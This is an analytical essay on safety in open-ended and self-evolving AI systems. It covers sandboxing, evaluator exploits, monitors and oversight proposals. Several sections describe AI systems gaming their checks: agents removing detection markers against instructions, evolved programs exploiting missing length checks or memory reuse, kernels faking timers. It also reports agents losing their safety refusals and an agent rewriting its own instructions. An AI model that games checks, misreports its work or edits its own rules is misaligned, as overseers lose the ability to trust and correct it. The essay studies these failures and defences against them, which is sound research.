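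Some systems save time by running several programs in one sandbox. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, checks several solutions to the same problem in a single sandbox request. A time limit on each solution keeps an endless loop from holding up the others. However, one solution could still change a file or setting that affects the next. A fresh environment for each solution would prevent this, but for harmless calculations the time saved by sharing may be worth the risk.

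Limits on memory, files and running time offer little protection if an experiment acts on the physical world. *The AI Scientist* warns about giving an AI research system access to "cloud labs", where robots carry out biology experiments that users order over the internet. A system looking for novel biological materials could create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone could intervene.

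## How do evolved programs exploit their evaluators?

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the computer, but the program's output still has to leave the sandbox for the evaluator to score it. If the evaluator has a flaw, even a perfectly contained program can get a high score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. A careless change to the code can cause it, without any malicious or clever design, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

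### A missing length check

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a simple case. A language model caches data about the text it has read, and this cache takes up a lot of memory. The study used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which tokens to keep when the cache has to shrink. Each program receives a budget, such as 12 per cent of the tokens, and returns a list of positions to keep. The evaluator then measures how well the model answers questions with the remaining cache.

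In one set of experiments, the winning programs from two of the four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model with its full cache. In both programs, a mutation had deleted the few characters that cut the list of positions to keep down to the budget. The evaluator didn't check the length of the list, so it accepted programs that returned every position and never shrank the cache. The researchers repaired both programs and retested them with 88 per cent of the cache removed. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the study's best policy.

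The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. This time the researchers had marked the code that trims the list as off limits, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers, and its standard prompt to the language model didn't mention them. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a program without the exploit that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program with altered trimming code took the lead with 95.6. The researchers discarded that result and reported the earlier program. Two companion runs had stalled, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the earlier program was a lucky find.

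### How selection spreads an exploit

A false score does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single test, because scores determine which programs become parents of later ones. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. When they ran Vesper on circle packing without a check for exploits, the highest recorded sum of radii was over 10 billion, compared with about 2.636 for the best genuine packings.

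An exploit could take over quickly under Vesper's settings. The search keeps five separate populations of up to five programs each, and 70 per cent of the time it picks a parent from the top fifth by score. In a population of five, the top fifth is a single program. If the rule applies within each population, an exploit with the top score would immediately become the parent of 70 per cent of the new candidates there. The search also regularly copies top programs into neighbouring populations.

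An exploit can also spread to an unrelated lineage, because OpenEvolve's prompts include other programs and the language model could copy a trick from one of them.

MAP-Elites slows the takeover if it picks parents evenly from all filled cells. Suppose 100 cells are full and one holds an exploit. Its offspring always inherit the exploit, land in a random cell and replace any legitimate program there. The exploit would then need about 520 evaluations on average to fill half the archive and about 1,040 to fill all of it. If someone noticed the problem halfway through, half the cells would still hold legitimate programs. But repairing the evaluator doesn't correct the stored scores, so the engineers would have to evaluate the whole archive again. Otherwise, the old exploits would keep their cells and continue to reproduce.

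The archive in the cache study gave less protection than this, partly because it favoured high-scoring and recent parents. Its descriptor also depended only on the program's text, which hardly changes when a few characters are deleted, so an exploit would often fall in the same cell as the legitimate program it came from and replace it.

Other archives have preserved a lineage of programs that didn't cheat. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. One experiment tried to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool, such as a test program, when they hadn't. The software added hidden markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the checker counted that text as an imitation of a tool's output.

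One agent removed the markers that the checker relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then had nothing to detect and gave the agent a high score, although the underlying problem remained. Another lineage improved how the software recorded tool use, and one of its agents scored 1.67 without exploiting the checker. A search that bred only from the agent that removed the markers would have lost that lineage.

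### What other evaluators failed to check

AlphaEvolve doesn't let evolved programs modify the evaluation function, but the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months, commonly encountered reward hacks. One reported that AlphaEvolve had defined its own kind of list and redefined its length. The evaluator presumably used the length given by the returned object's own code. It could have avoided this by first converting the result into an ordinary list of numbers.

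An evaluator can also wrongly count a failed test as a success. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's safeguards by using AlphaEvolve to search for prompts that would get past them. The search sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the server running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. Counting missing responses as failures mitigated the problem.

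The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a Sakana AI system that evolved kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. In February 2025 the company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outside analysts couldn't confirm this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

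*Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluator ran a correct reference program and then the kernel under test, which could receive the same memory for its output. That memory still held the right answers, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Running the tested kernel first removed the flaw.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

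Isolating the evaluator can protect its code and data from tampering, but it can't fix a flawed scoring rule. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on improving the software around an AI agent, keeps the scoring code outside the sandbox where the model works. The model can read validation results but can't change them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which concerns model training rather than program evolution, describes scoring each submission in a separate environment so that changes to the original environment don't carry over.

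Programs can misuse an evaluator without changing it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a search for ways to schedule work on cloud computers. Some evolved programs found the evaluator's functions in the list of running functions and tried to use them to compare possible answers before submitting the best one. Running the program in a separate process and passing only its answer to the evaluator would prevent this.

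The cache study proposes changing about ten lines of OpenEvolve so that it rejects edits outside the permitted block. It also proposes adding a sentence about this restriction to the language model's prompt, which may reduce wasted edits but wouldn't enforce the restriction without the code change.

Hiding the evaluator may also help. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, agents exploited the checking functions more often when they could see them. But hiding the evaluator gives an honest agent less information about what it did wrong.

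### Checking every condition

The simplest defence against a flawed scoring rule is to list every condition a valid output must meet and test them all before scoring. In the cache study, the evaluator now checks that the positions are unique and exist in the text, and that their number matches the budget. If a program fails any of these checks, the evaluator labels it invalid instead of giving it a low score.

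A strict condition can reject good programs. The study's best policy keeps text in chunks of 20 tokens, so for a text of 4,096 tokens and a budget of 12 per cent, it can keep 480 or 500 tokens but not exactly 491. An exact-length rule would have rejected this policy, so the researchers used a looser rule for policies that work in chunks. A looser rule still needs an upper limit, or a program that keeps everything could pass again.

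Small tolerances can also change the problem. When OpenEvolve checks whether circles overlap, it allows an error of one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's version allows none. *ThetaEvolve* used the tolerant check and then shrank the circles slightly to meet the strict one. Shrinking 26 radii by a millionth each lowers their sum by only 0.000026, and the system's lead over AlphaEvolve was about 0.00012, so it kept the record. The same paper found typing errors in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers had supplied for another problem. Because it corrected them, its results on that problem are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

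### Exact and independent verification

Some conditions must hold in infinitely many cases, so an evaluator that tests only a sample can miss violations. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such evaluators, for example when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only separate points.

Suppose a function must never fall below zero, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at each of those points, but is −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. Checking random points would make the exploit much harder, and a mathematical proof would rule it out.

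Georgiev and colleagues obtained a formal proof for one family of constructions. AlphaEvolve found a general pattern, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and another called AlphaProof translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This worked for a problem in three dimensions, but the proof in four dimensions used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers checked it by hand. Formal proof gives the strongest protection, but only for problems that people can state exactly and existing tools can handle. It also shows only that the result meets the stated condition, which may not be the one the designer wanted.

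### Held-out tests

Engineers can also test programs on cases not used in the search, which exposes programs that work only on the cases they evolved on. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes kernels that gave correct results on the tested inputs but silently failed on others they were supposed to handle. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana AI's follow-up work, reports that some kernels passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The company built a stricter benchmark in response.

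Evolved programs can exploit safety scores too. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software around a coding agent to make the agent's code more secure. The original software scored 46.7 on the 30 tasks used in the search. One evolved version scored 100, with every program working and every attack blocked, but this score was an artefact. When the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same tasks, it repeatedly produced agents with the tasks' pattern of crashes hard-coded. The researchers therefore judge security on separate tasks.

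Held-out data can also show how much of an improvement is real. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs. The errors it was minimising fell sharply early on, but performance on test data improved less than that suggested. The researchers think the search had partly selected for lucky random starting values, much as a noisy quality-diversity search collects lucky elites. They reduced the effect by training each design several times from different starting values.

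The weighted test error still fell from 3.53 per cent for the starting design to 2.53 per cent for the final one, which closed about half the gap to the best possible probe. The test data contained different kinds of prompts from the search data, so luck may not explain the whole shortfall.

Testing on new data can't reveal a flaw that affects every test. The cache study already scored its candidates on held-out questions, and the program that kept the full cache got 95.6. More new questions wouldn't expose the exploit, because a model with its full cache will answer those well too. Exposing it would require checking the length of the list.

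### A critique before the run

AlphaEvolve's developers learned from earlier experiments which mistakes commonly lead to reward hacks, and put this knowledge into a prompt for a critique agent. Before an expensive run, the agent reads the problem description, starting program and evaluation function, and warns of known weaknesses. Users can also run a short local test of the setup.

Mathematicians found the critique helpful, but exploits still appeared during runs. Users often launched a short experiment, watched for suspicious progress, corrected the evaluator and started again. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* doesn't compare experiments with and without the critique agent. Its researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the evidence for their tools as limited. A record of past mistakes is also unlikely to include a new one, such as accepting a list object that redefines its own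 length.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) applies a similar check to each program when training a model to do machine-learning tasks. Its smaller models often shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it. A language model now reads each program before it runs. Programs flagged as suspected exploits don't run and receive a score of −0.5. This saves computing time, but a valid program flagged by mistake is never tested.

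### A second agent that inspects candidates

In Vesper, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search then bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on circle packing with two models writing the programs, and with and without access to a database of earlier attempts. Each setup had the same budget of language-model text and ran twice.

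| Model and access to earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Programs produced with / without inspection | Best score with / without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, no access | 7.8% | 338 / 452 | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| Stronger, access | 16.6% | 568 / 742 | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| Weaker, no access | 0% | 101 / 110 | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |
| Weaker, access | 0% | 87 / 90 | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |

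Ishibashi and colleagues removed any score above 3 from the runs without inspection before reporting the best score. With inspection, the stronger model's best score was the same in one setup and lower in the other, so these figures don't support their claim that inspection improved its results. Inspection also used up part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

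They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The difference between the two models is large, but it comes from one problem and two runs per setup. The inspecting agent also used the weaker model, so it may have missed some exploits. Nobody labelled the programs independently, so the percentages show only how many programs the agent flagged, and its rates of missed exploits and false alarms are unknown.

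*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combined a language model that reads the code with automatic checks while kernels run. Together they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. The most common exploits were:

- calculating with less precise numbers than the task required (259 kernels)
- replacing the functions that measure running time (134)
- putting work in a separate queue of chip operations that the timer didn't record (100)
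- saving correct results during the correctness test and replaying them during the speed test (67)

These figures show that such exploits are common when agents optimise kernels for speed. Like Vesper's, they don't show how many got through.

### Rejecting a valid but strange solution

A search for new programs is supposed to produce strange ones, so a suspicious judge may reject what the designer hoped to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the exploits and 5 per cent of the legitimate programs. It would flag 90 exploits and 45 legitimate programs, so a third of the flagged programs would be legitimate. It would miss ten exploits, and one of them could still become the parent of most new programs. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were exploits, about 85 per cent of the flagged programs would be legitimate.

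The probe search shows why strangeness is poor evidence of an exploit. Late in the run, the best programs contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked the model for a crazy idea. Those comments might well have made a reviewer distrust the programs, but the design that Kramár and colleagues took from the end of the run did better on test data than both the starting design and one from earlier in the search.

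Applying a limit on the score takes less computation than using a judge, but whether it is safe depends on how the limit was derived. Circles that fit in a unit square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Removing scores above 3 from the Vesper results therefore couldn't remove a valid packing, though an exploit with a reported score of 2.7 would still pass.

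The cloud-scheduling study had no such proof. Its legitimate programs reached scores of about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers removed every program that scored above 0.015. That limit would also remove a genuine breakthrough. Having a person review these programs would preserve the breakthrough, and not using them as parents until they had been reviewed would keep any exploits from spreading.

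## What can be done when the dangers cannot be listed in advance?

A force limit on a crawling robot, a lower bound in safe optimisation and a validity check on an evolved program all require someone to define harm in advance. Sheth and colleagues argue that this is hard for open-ended systems, which keep producing things their designers didn't plan for, because nobody can list the ways an unknown product might fail. The designer of a system that makes scientific discoveries can forbid known poisons, but not a discovery whose dangerous use nobody has thought of.

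Much simpler agents already behave in ways few designers would have listed in advance. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a customer-service agent that remembers past cases and how customers rated them. Refunds had coincided with good ratings, so the agent started offering refunds to people who hadn't asked for one. A medical agent with a similar memory reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Designers can easily write rules against both behaviors, but only after someone has seen the first case.

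Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs no list of dangers, but nobody can run it outside very simple environments. Practical proposals use cruder substitutes for a list.

### Measured drift in agents that change themselves

Several studies have measured how safety changes in language-model systems that modify themselves as they work. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked models from three families under two self-improvement algorithms, and *SEABench* (2026) compared evolved and unevolved agents built on three base models. Their results can be compared with those for a coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

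| Study | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | The coding agent's memory, over three rounds of tasks | Refused 99.4% of harmful requests; attacks succeeded in 0.6% | Refused 54.4%; attacks succeeded in 20.6% |
| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* | The model, over 500 steps | Refused 96–99% | Refused about 70–75% |
| *SEABench* | The agent | 833 safety failures in 3,435 attempts | 1,105 in 3,435 attempts |

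The coding agent's underlying model did not change. The agent only summarised strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers then put those summaries in its prompt along with harmful requests. The fall in refusals somewhat overstates the harm, because more than half of the requests the agent no longer refused still didn't succeed.

The same researchers also followed models that set their own coding problems and trained on them. They tested the models every ten steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses drifted down. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, avoided phishing websites before its self-training but not afterwards.

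In *SEABench*, the failure rate rose from 24 to 32 per cent, while the share of tasks completed rose from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. Some of the extra failures may have occurred because the evolved agents got further into hard tasks, where they had more opportunities to do harm.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, offers the general explanation that safety measures tend to reduce performance somewhat, so selection removes them if the score covers only capability. The survey also warns, based on a calculation rather than measurements, that a loss of 1 per cent per generation adds up to about 40 per cent after 50 generations. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps but later levelled off above 70 per cent. If they had kept falling at the same proportional rate, they would have ended near 60 per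 cent.

The evidence that self-modification can erode safety is fairly strong because it comes from several kinds of system, but these systems were changing to become more capable rather than more novel.

### The proposals

Sheth and colleagues present most of the following proposals as research directions but don't test them. The proposal about interesting tasks comes from a separate line of work.

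| Proposal | What goes in | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbourhood of safe behaviour | Behaviours known to be safe, a measure of distance and a maximum distance | Whether a candidate is close enough to try |
| A novelty or complexity budget | A measure of change and a cap on it | Whether a new artefact differs too much from the last one |
| Written rules | A set of principles and a language model to apply them | Whether a candidate breaks a rule |
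| A corrected model of interestingness | Possible tasks, the agent's record so far, and feedback | Which tasks the agent practises |
| Adaptive oversight | New artefacts and experience with earlier ones | Whether to accept an artefact, stop it or send it to a person |
| Limits on action | A list of permitted actions | What the system can affect |

### Neighbourhoods and budgets

A search confined to a fixed neighbourhood eventually runs out of new behaviours. Suppose behaviour is a single number, the known-safe behaviour is 0, and the search may go up to 1 away from it in either direction. If two behaviours count as different only when they are at least 0.1 apart, the neighbourhood holds at most 21 different behaviours.

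The designer can let the neighbourhood grow by treating each newly accepted behaviour as another safe centre. After ten steps, the search could be ten times as far from its starting point as after one, and its safety would depend on ten decisions. SafeOpt grows its region in a similar way, but it measures a safety margin at each step. Where nobody knows what to measure, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate a candidate's novelty and risk. The neighbourhood is then only as reliable as those estimates. Tests of this approach on robots and in optimisation had a margin to measure, so they don't settle whether it would work without one.

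A budget caps how much an artefact may differ from the one before, or how much more complex it may be, so that human overseers can keep up. POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses, provides some indirect support for this approach. Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's learnability to its small mutations, which make a course's ancestry a good guide to its features.

A budget has two weaknesses. A small change can do great harm, as when one altered folder name makes a program delete the wrong files, and small changes accumulate. Suppose safety falls by 1 per cent per generation, and a monitor raises an alarm if an agent is 5 per cent less safe than its predecessor. The alarm never sounds, but it would sound in the sixth generation if the monitor compared each agent with the first one.

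That comparison works for safety scores, but it would defeat the purpose of searching for novelty, because a cap on the total distance from the first artefact would turn the budget back into a fixed neighbourhood. The safety comparison also needs a test that detects the relevant harm, so it helps more with gradual losses of known kinds of safety than with new dangers.

### Rules applied by a language model

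General principles may apply to situations their writers didn't foresee. A rule such as "do not deceive the user" covers many more cases than a list of forbidden sentences. Sheth and colleagues propose giving such rules to a language model, which would reason about whether each candidate complies. They cite research suggesting that language models can judge compliance well if they first reason for long enough. But judging a single request is easier than screening the output of a search that runs for months and builds new candidates from those that pass.

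Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that rules don't cover every harm. An agent may also be able to change its own instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Storing the rules where the agent can't edit them would prevent this failure, but the language model could still misjudge an unusual case.

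### Models of what people find interesting

An open-ended learner can waste its time on endless variations of tasks that it has already mastered, such as arranging cutlery in slightly new ways. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to steer an agent away from them. The name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", and the method chooses tasks in three steps:

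1. Give each task a weight according to how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing.
2. Tell the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and have it predict which others people would find interesting.
3. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then choose tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The main test used a simplified version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. With OMNI, it learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when it used only the first step and 3 when it chose tasks uniformly at random.

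Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting the language model with feedback from people or another AI system, so that it is less likely to select dangerous tasks. They haven't tested this, since their experiments measured only learning. Multiplying the weights of dangerous tasks by 0.001, as with boring ones, would be too weak, because a thousand dangerous tasks would together still come up as often as one ordinary task. A designer who wants to exclude them has to set their weights to zero.

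Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of interestingness to reveal flaws once a system optimises against it, so the corrections would have to continue. One experiment shows how a correction can work. They added tasks with different names but the same content, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". The language model labelled the duplicates boring, but the agent could not recognise that the words meant the same thing, so it needed to practise both. The agent learned 307 tasks, compared with 389 for an agent guided by the researchers' own labels. After the researchers described this limitation in the prompt, the total rose to 393.

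The researchers could investigate that mistake because they had their own labels to compare with, but no such labels exist for a danger nobody has thought of.

Human feedback also has limits. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that asking people to guide a search can become too expensive, and suggest training a model of their preferences to do some of the work. They mention earlier experiments in which human input made novelty search more efficient, and propose testing whether it also makes the results safer. Sheth and colleagues warn that people who spend a long time with a system's products may come to share the values those products express, and their feedback would then stop correcting the system.

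### Oversight that changes with the system

A person can inspect only a small share of what a fast system produces. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose layers of oversight, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable model or a person. If the monitor flags 2 per cent of 10,000 artefacts, people have to read 200. They never see a harmful artefact that the monitor classifies as ordinary, so the monitor has to learn to recognise new kinds of artefact as they appear. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseer could be an open-ended system that evolves alongside the system it oversees.

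An overseer that learns may miss a gradual decline if it treats the system's recent output as normal. Keeping some fixed tests from the beginning would guard against this, at least for the harms those tests cover.

*DoppelVet* (2026) provides evidence for a simpler form of continuing oversight, a check on every update an agent makes to itself. This check compares versions of the agent, whereas the three rival methods judge only the proposed new one. In the experiment, agents went through ten generations, and each accepted version became the basis for the next.

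With monitoring and rollback switched off, the original rule for accepting updates let through a harmful one in 47 per cent of runs, and safety declined at some point in 30 per cent. The other checks tested reduced the share of runs in which safety declined to between 7 and 18 per cent. DoppelVet reduced it to 0.4 per cent, and let through harmful updates in 0.9 per cent of runs. It also kept about 90 per cent of the opportunities for safe updates, more than any of the other checks.

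This is good evidence that checking each change can prevent drift, but DoppelVet may be less reliable in other settings. Given a random unsafe case and a random safe one, it ranked the unsafe case as riskier 97 per cent of the time on one of its own test sets, but 69 per cent on a set of retail tasks and 77 per cent on an outside benchmark. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers also needed a definition of harm to count the failures, so the experiment doesn't show that DoppelVet would catch a kind of harm nobody had defined.

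### Limits on what the system can affect

Designers can restrict a system's actions without knowing which of them would be harmful. According to *Your Agent May Misevolve*, agents that collect tools from the internet failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. An agent that can't install outside tools doesn't have to recognise the malicious ones, but it could still write a faulty tool itself. In the same study, agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76 per cent of cases.

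Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting real-world actions while better oversight develops, and using simulations to predict where a sequence of artefacts may lead. Limits on action have had the most practical use of all the proposals, because people already run evolved programs in sandboxes. These limits protect less well against harmful information. If a system inside a perfect sandbox prints instructions for making a pathogen, a reader can still follow them. A designer could block the system's output, but would also lose any useful discoveries in it.

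### Can safety, speed and novelty all be maximised?

Each of these proposals involves a trade-off, which Sheth and colleagues believe is unavoidable. They define speed as the rate at which a system generates new artefacts, novelty as how original those artefacts are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harmful outcomes. They claim that improving any two necessarily worsens the third, and call the trade-off "structural rather than accidental".

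Their example is again OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and its public collection of add-on skills had grown to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that collection. These figures fit the claim, but they describe one fast-growing project, with no slower one for comparison. The vulnerabilities may have come from poor review, which the project could have improved without slowing down.

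Sheth and colleagues assert the claim without deriving it from their definition of open-endedness. It doesn't follow from that definition, since the system that composes harmless melodies could get faster and more original without becoming less safe.

A trade-off does follow if safety depends on a fixed amount of human review. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day and needs 4 minutes to review a familiar kind of artefact and 12 for a novel one. The reviewer can check 120 familiar artefacts or 40 novel ones a day. If the system produces 100 novel artefacts a day, at least 60 of them have to wait or go out unchecked. A second reviewer or a better tool would allow more reviews, but the designer still has to choose how to use whatever review time is available.

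Some methods improve on two of the three at once. In simulation, reset-free QD almost never left its safe area and still built a slightly better archive than its closest rival with the same number of trials. DoppelVet prevented more harm and blocked fewer safe updates than the rival checks, although the published figures don't cover novelty or the time the check takes.

Such results refute the claim that improving two of the three must always worsen the third. They don't refute the weaker claim, which Sheth and colleagues also make, that no system can maximize all three. A badly designed system can improve on all three until it reaches the limit of what is possible, and after that, improving one means worsening another. DoppelVet still blocked about a tenth of the safe updates, but nobody has shown where the limit lies, so it's unclear how close DoppelVet is to it.

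Ecoffet and colleagues described a similar tension more cautiously in 2020. They imagined one society that shares all its research freely and another in which a central agency decides what scientists may study. The first may spread dangerous discoveries, and the second may discover very little. Ecoffet and colleagues left open whether anyone can resolve this tension. Sheth and colleagues don't offer evidence that settles the question, but their practical advice doesn't depend on their stronger claim. They want designers to choose the balance openly, with more freedom for art and games and slower exploration for drug discovery.

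### Guidance at each exchange

A designer could avoid the problem by not building open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues argue that this would also mean giving up artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. A system with this ability would have to make discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. They think a model trained once on a fixed dataset is unlikely to acquire this ability, because someone who had learned the patterns in the data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. Records of human culture also seldom preserve the trial and error behind a discovery.

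The first part of the argument is nearly true by definition. The part about data is a judgement about efficiency, and Hughes and colleagues say they don't claim that a sufficient dataset is impossible. The argument also doesn't show that a superhuman system must run forever or act without supervision.

For safety, they divide the joint work of people and AI into exchanges of knowledge, and look for a way to guide each one:

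- When AI builds on its own discoveries, designers can use safe exploration and penalties for side effects.
- When people try to understand those discoveries, tools can explain them, or designers can build systems whose purpose includes teaching people.
- When people direct the AI, they can choose which discoveries it should pursue, and it should bring unexpected ones to their attention.
- When society responds, governments and other institutions can adapt their rules.

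They add that the process as a whole could fail even if each exchange were safe, so people would also need to monitor it and respond quickly to new problems.

Their best argument is that safety and usefulness partly coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it or learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended for them. Their example of learning from a superhuman system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Players who studied its moves improved their results against it. Learnability is a weaker requirement than safety, though, because people can get better at predicting a system's products on average and still fail to predict a harmful one.

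The timing of each exchange also matters. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, most of the measured decline happened within 200 steps, so people who checked only after 500 would have been too late to prevent it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that directing a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

### Three objections to putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues respond to the view that groups of interacting agents may develop cooperation without rules from above. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long-running, weakly constrained one, and that groups can also amplify failures. This seems right, since agents can cooperate on something harmful as easily as on something useful.

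Other researchers see open-ended search as a safety tool, because it can find varied ways to make a model fail. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that its ability to discover new things can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, since a search that finds faults for engineers to repair may still need to run in a sandbox.

The most sceptical view is that safety measures for open-ended systems will either fail or restrict the systems so much that they lose their value, and that too much caution delays useful research. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want broad restrictions, and that finding risks early can prevent both accidents and hasty regulation later. This addresses the worry about delay, but not the worry that the measures won't work. DoppelVet addresses that worry better, because it stopped nearly all harmful updates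 and kept most of the safe ones, though only for harms that its researchers already knew how to recognise.
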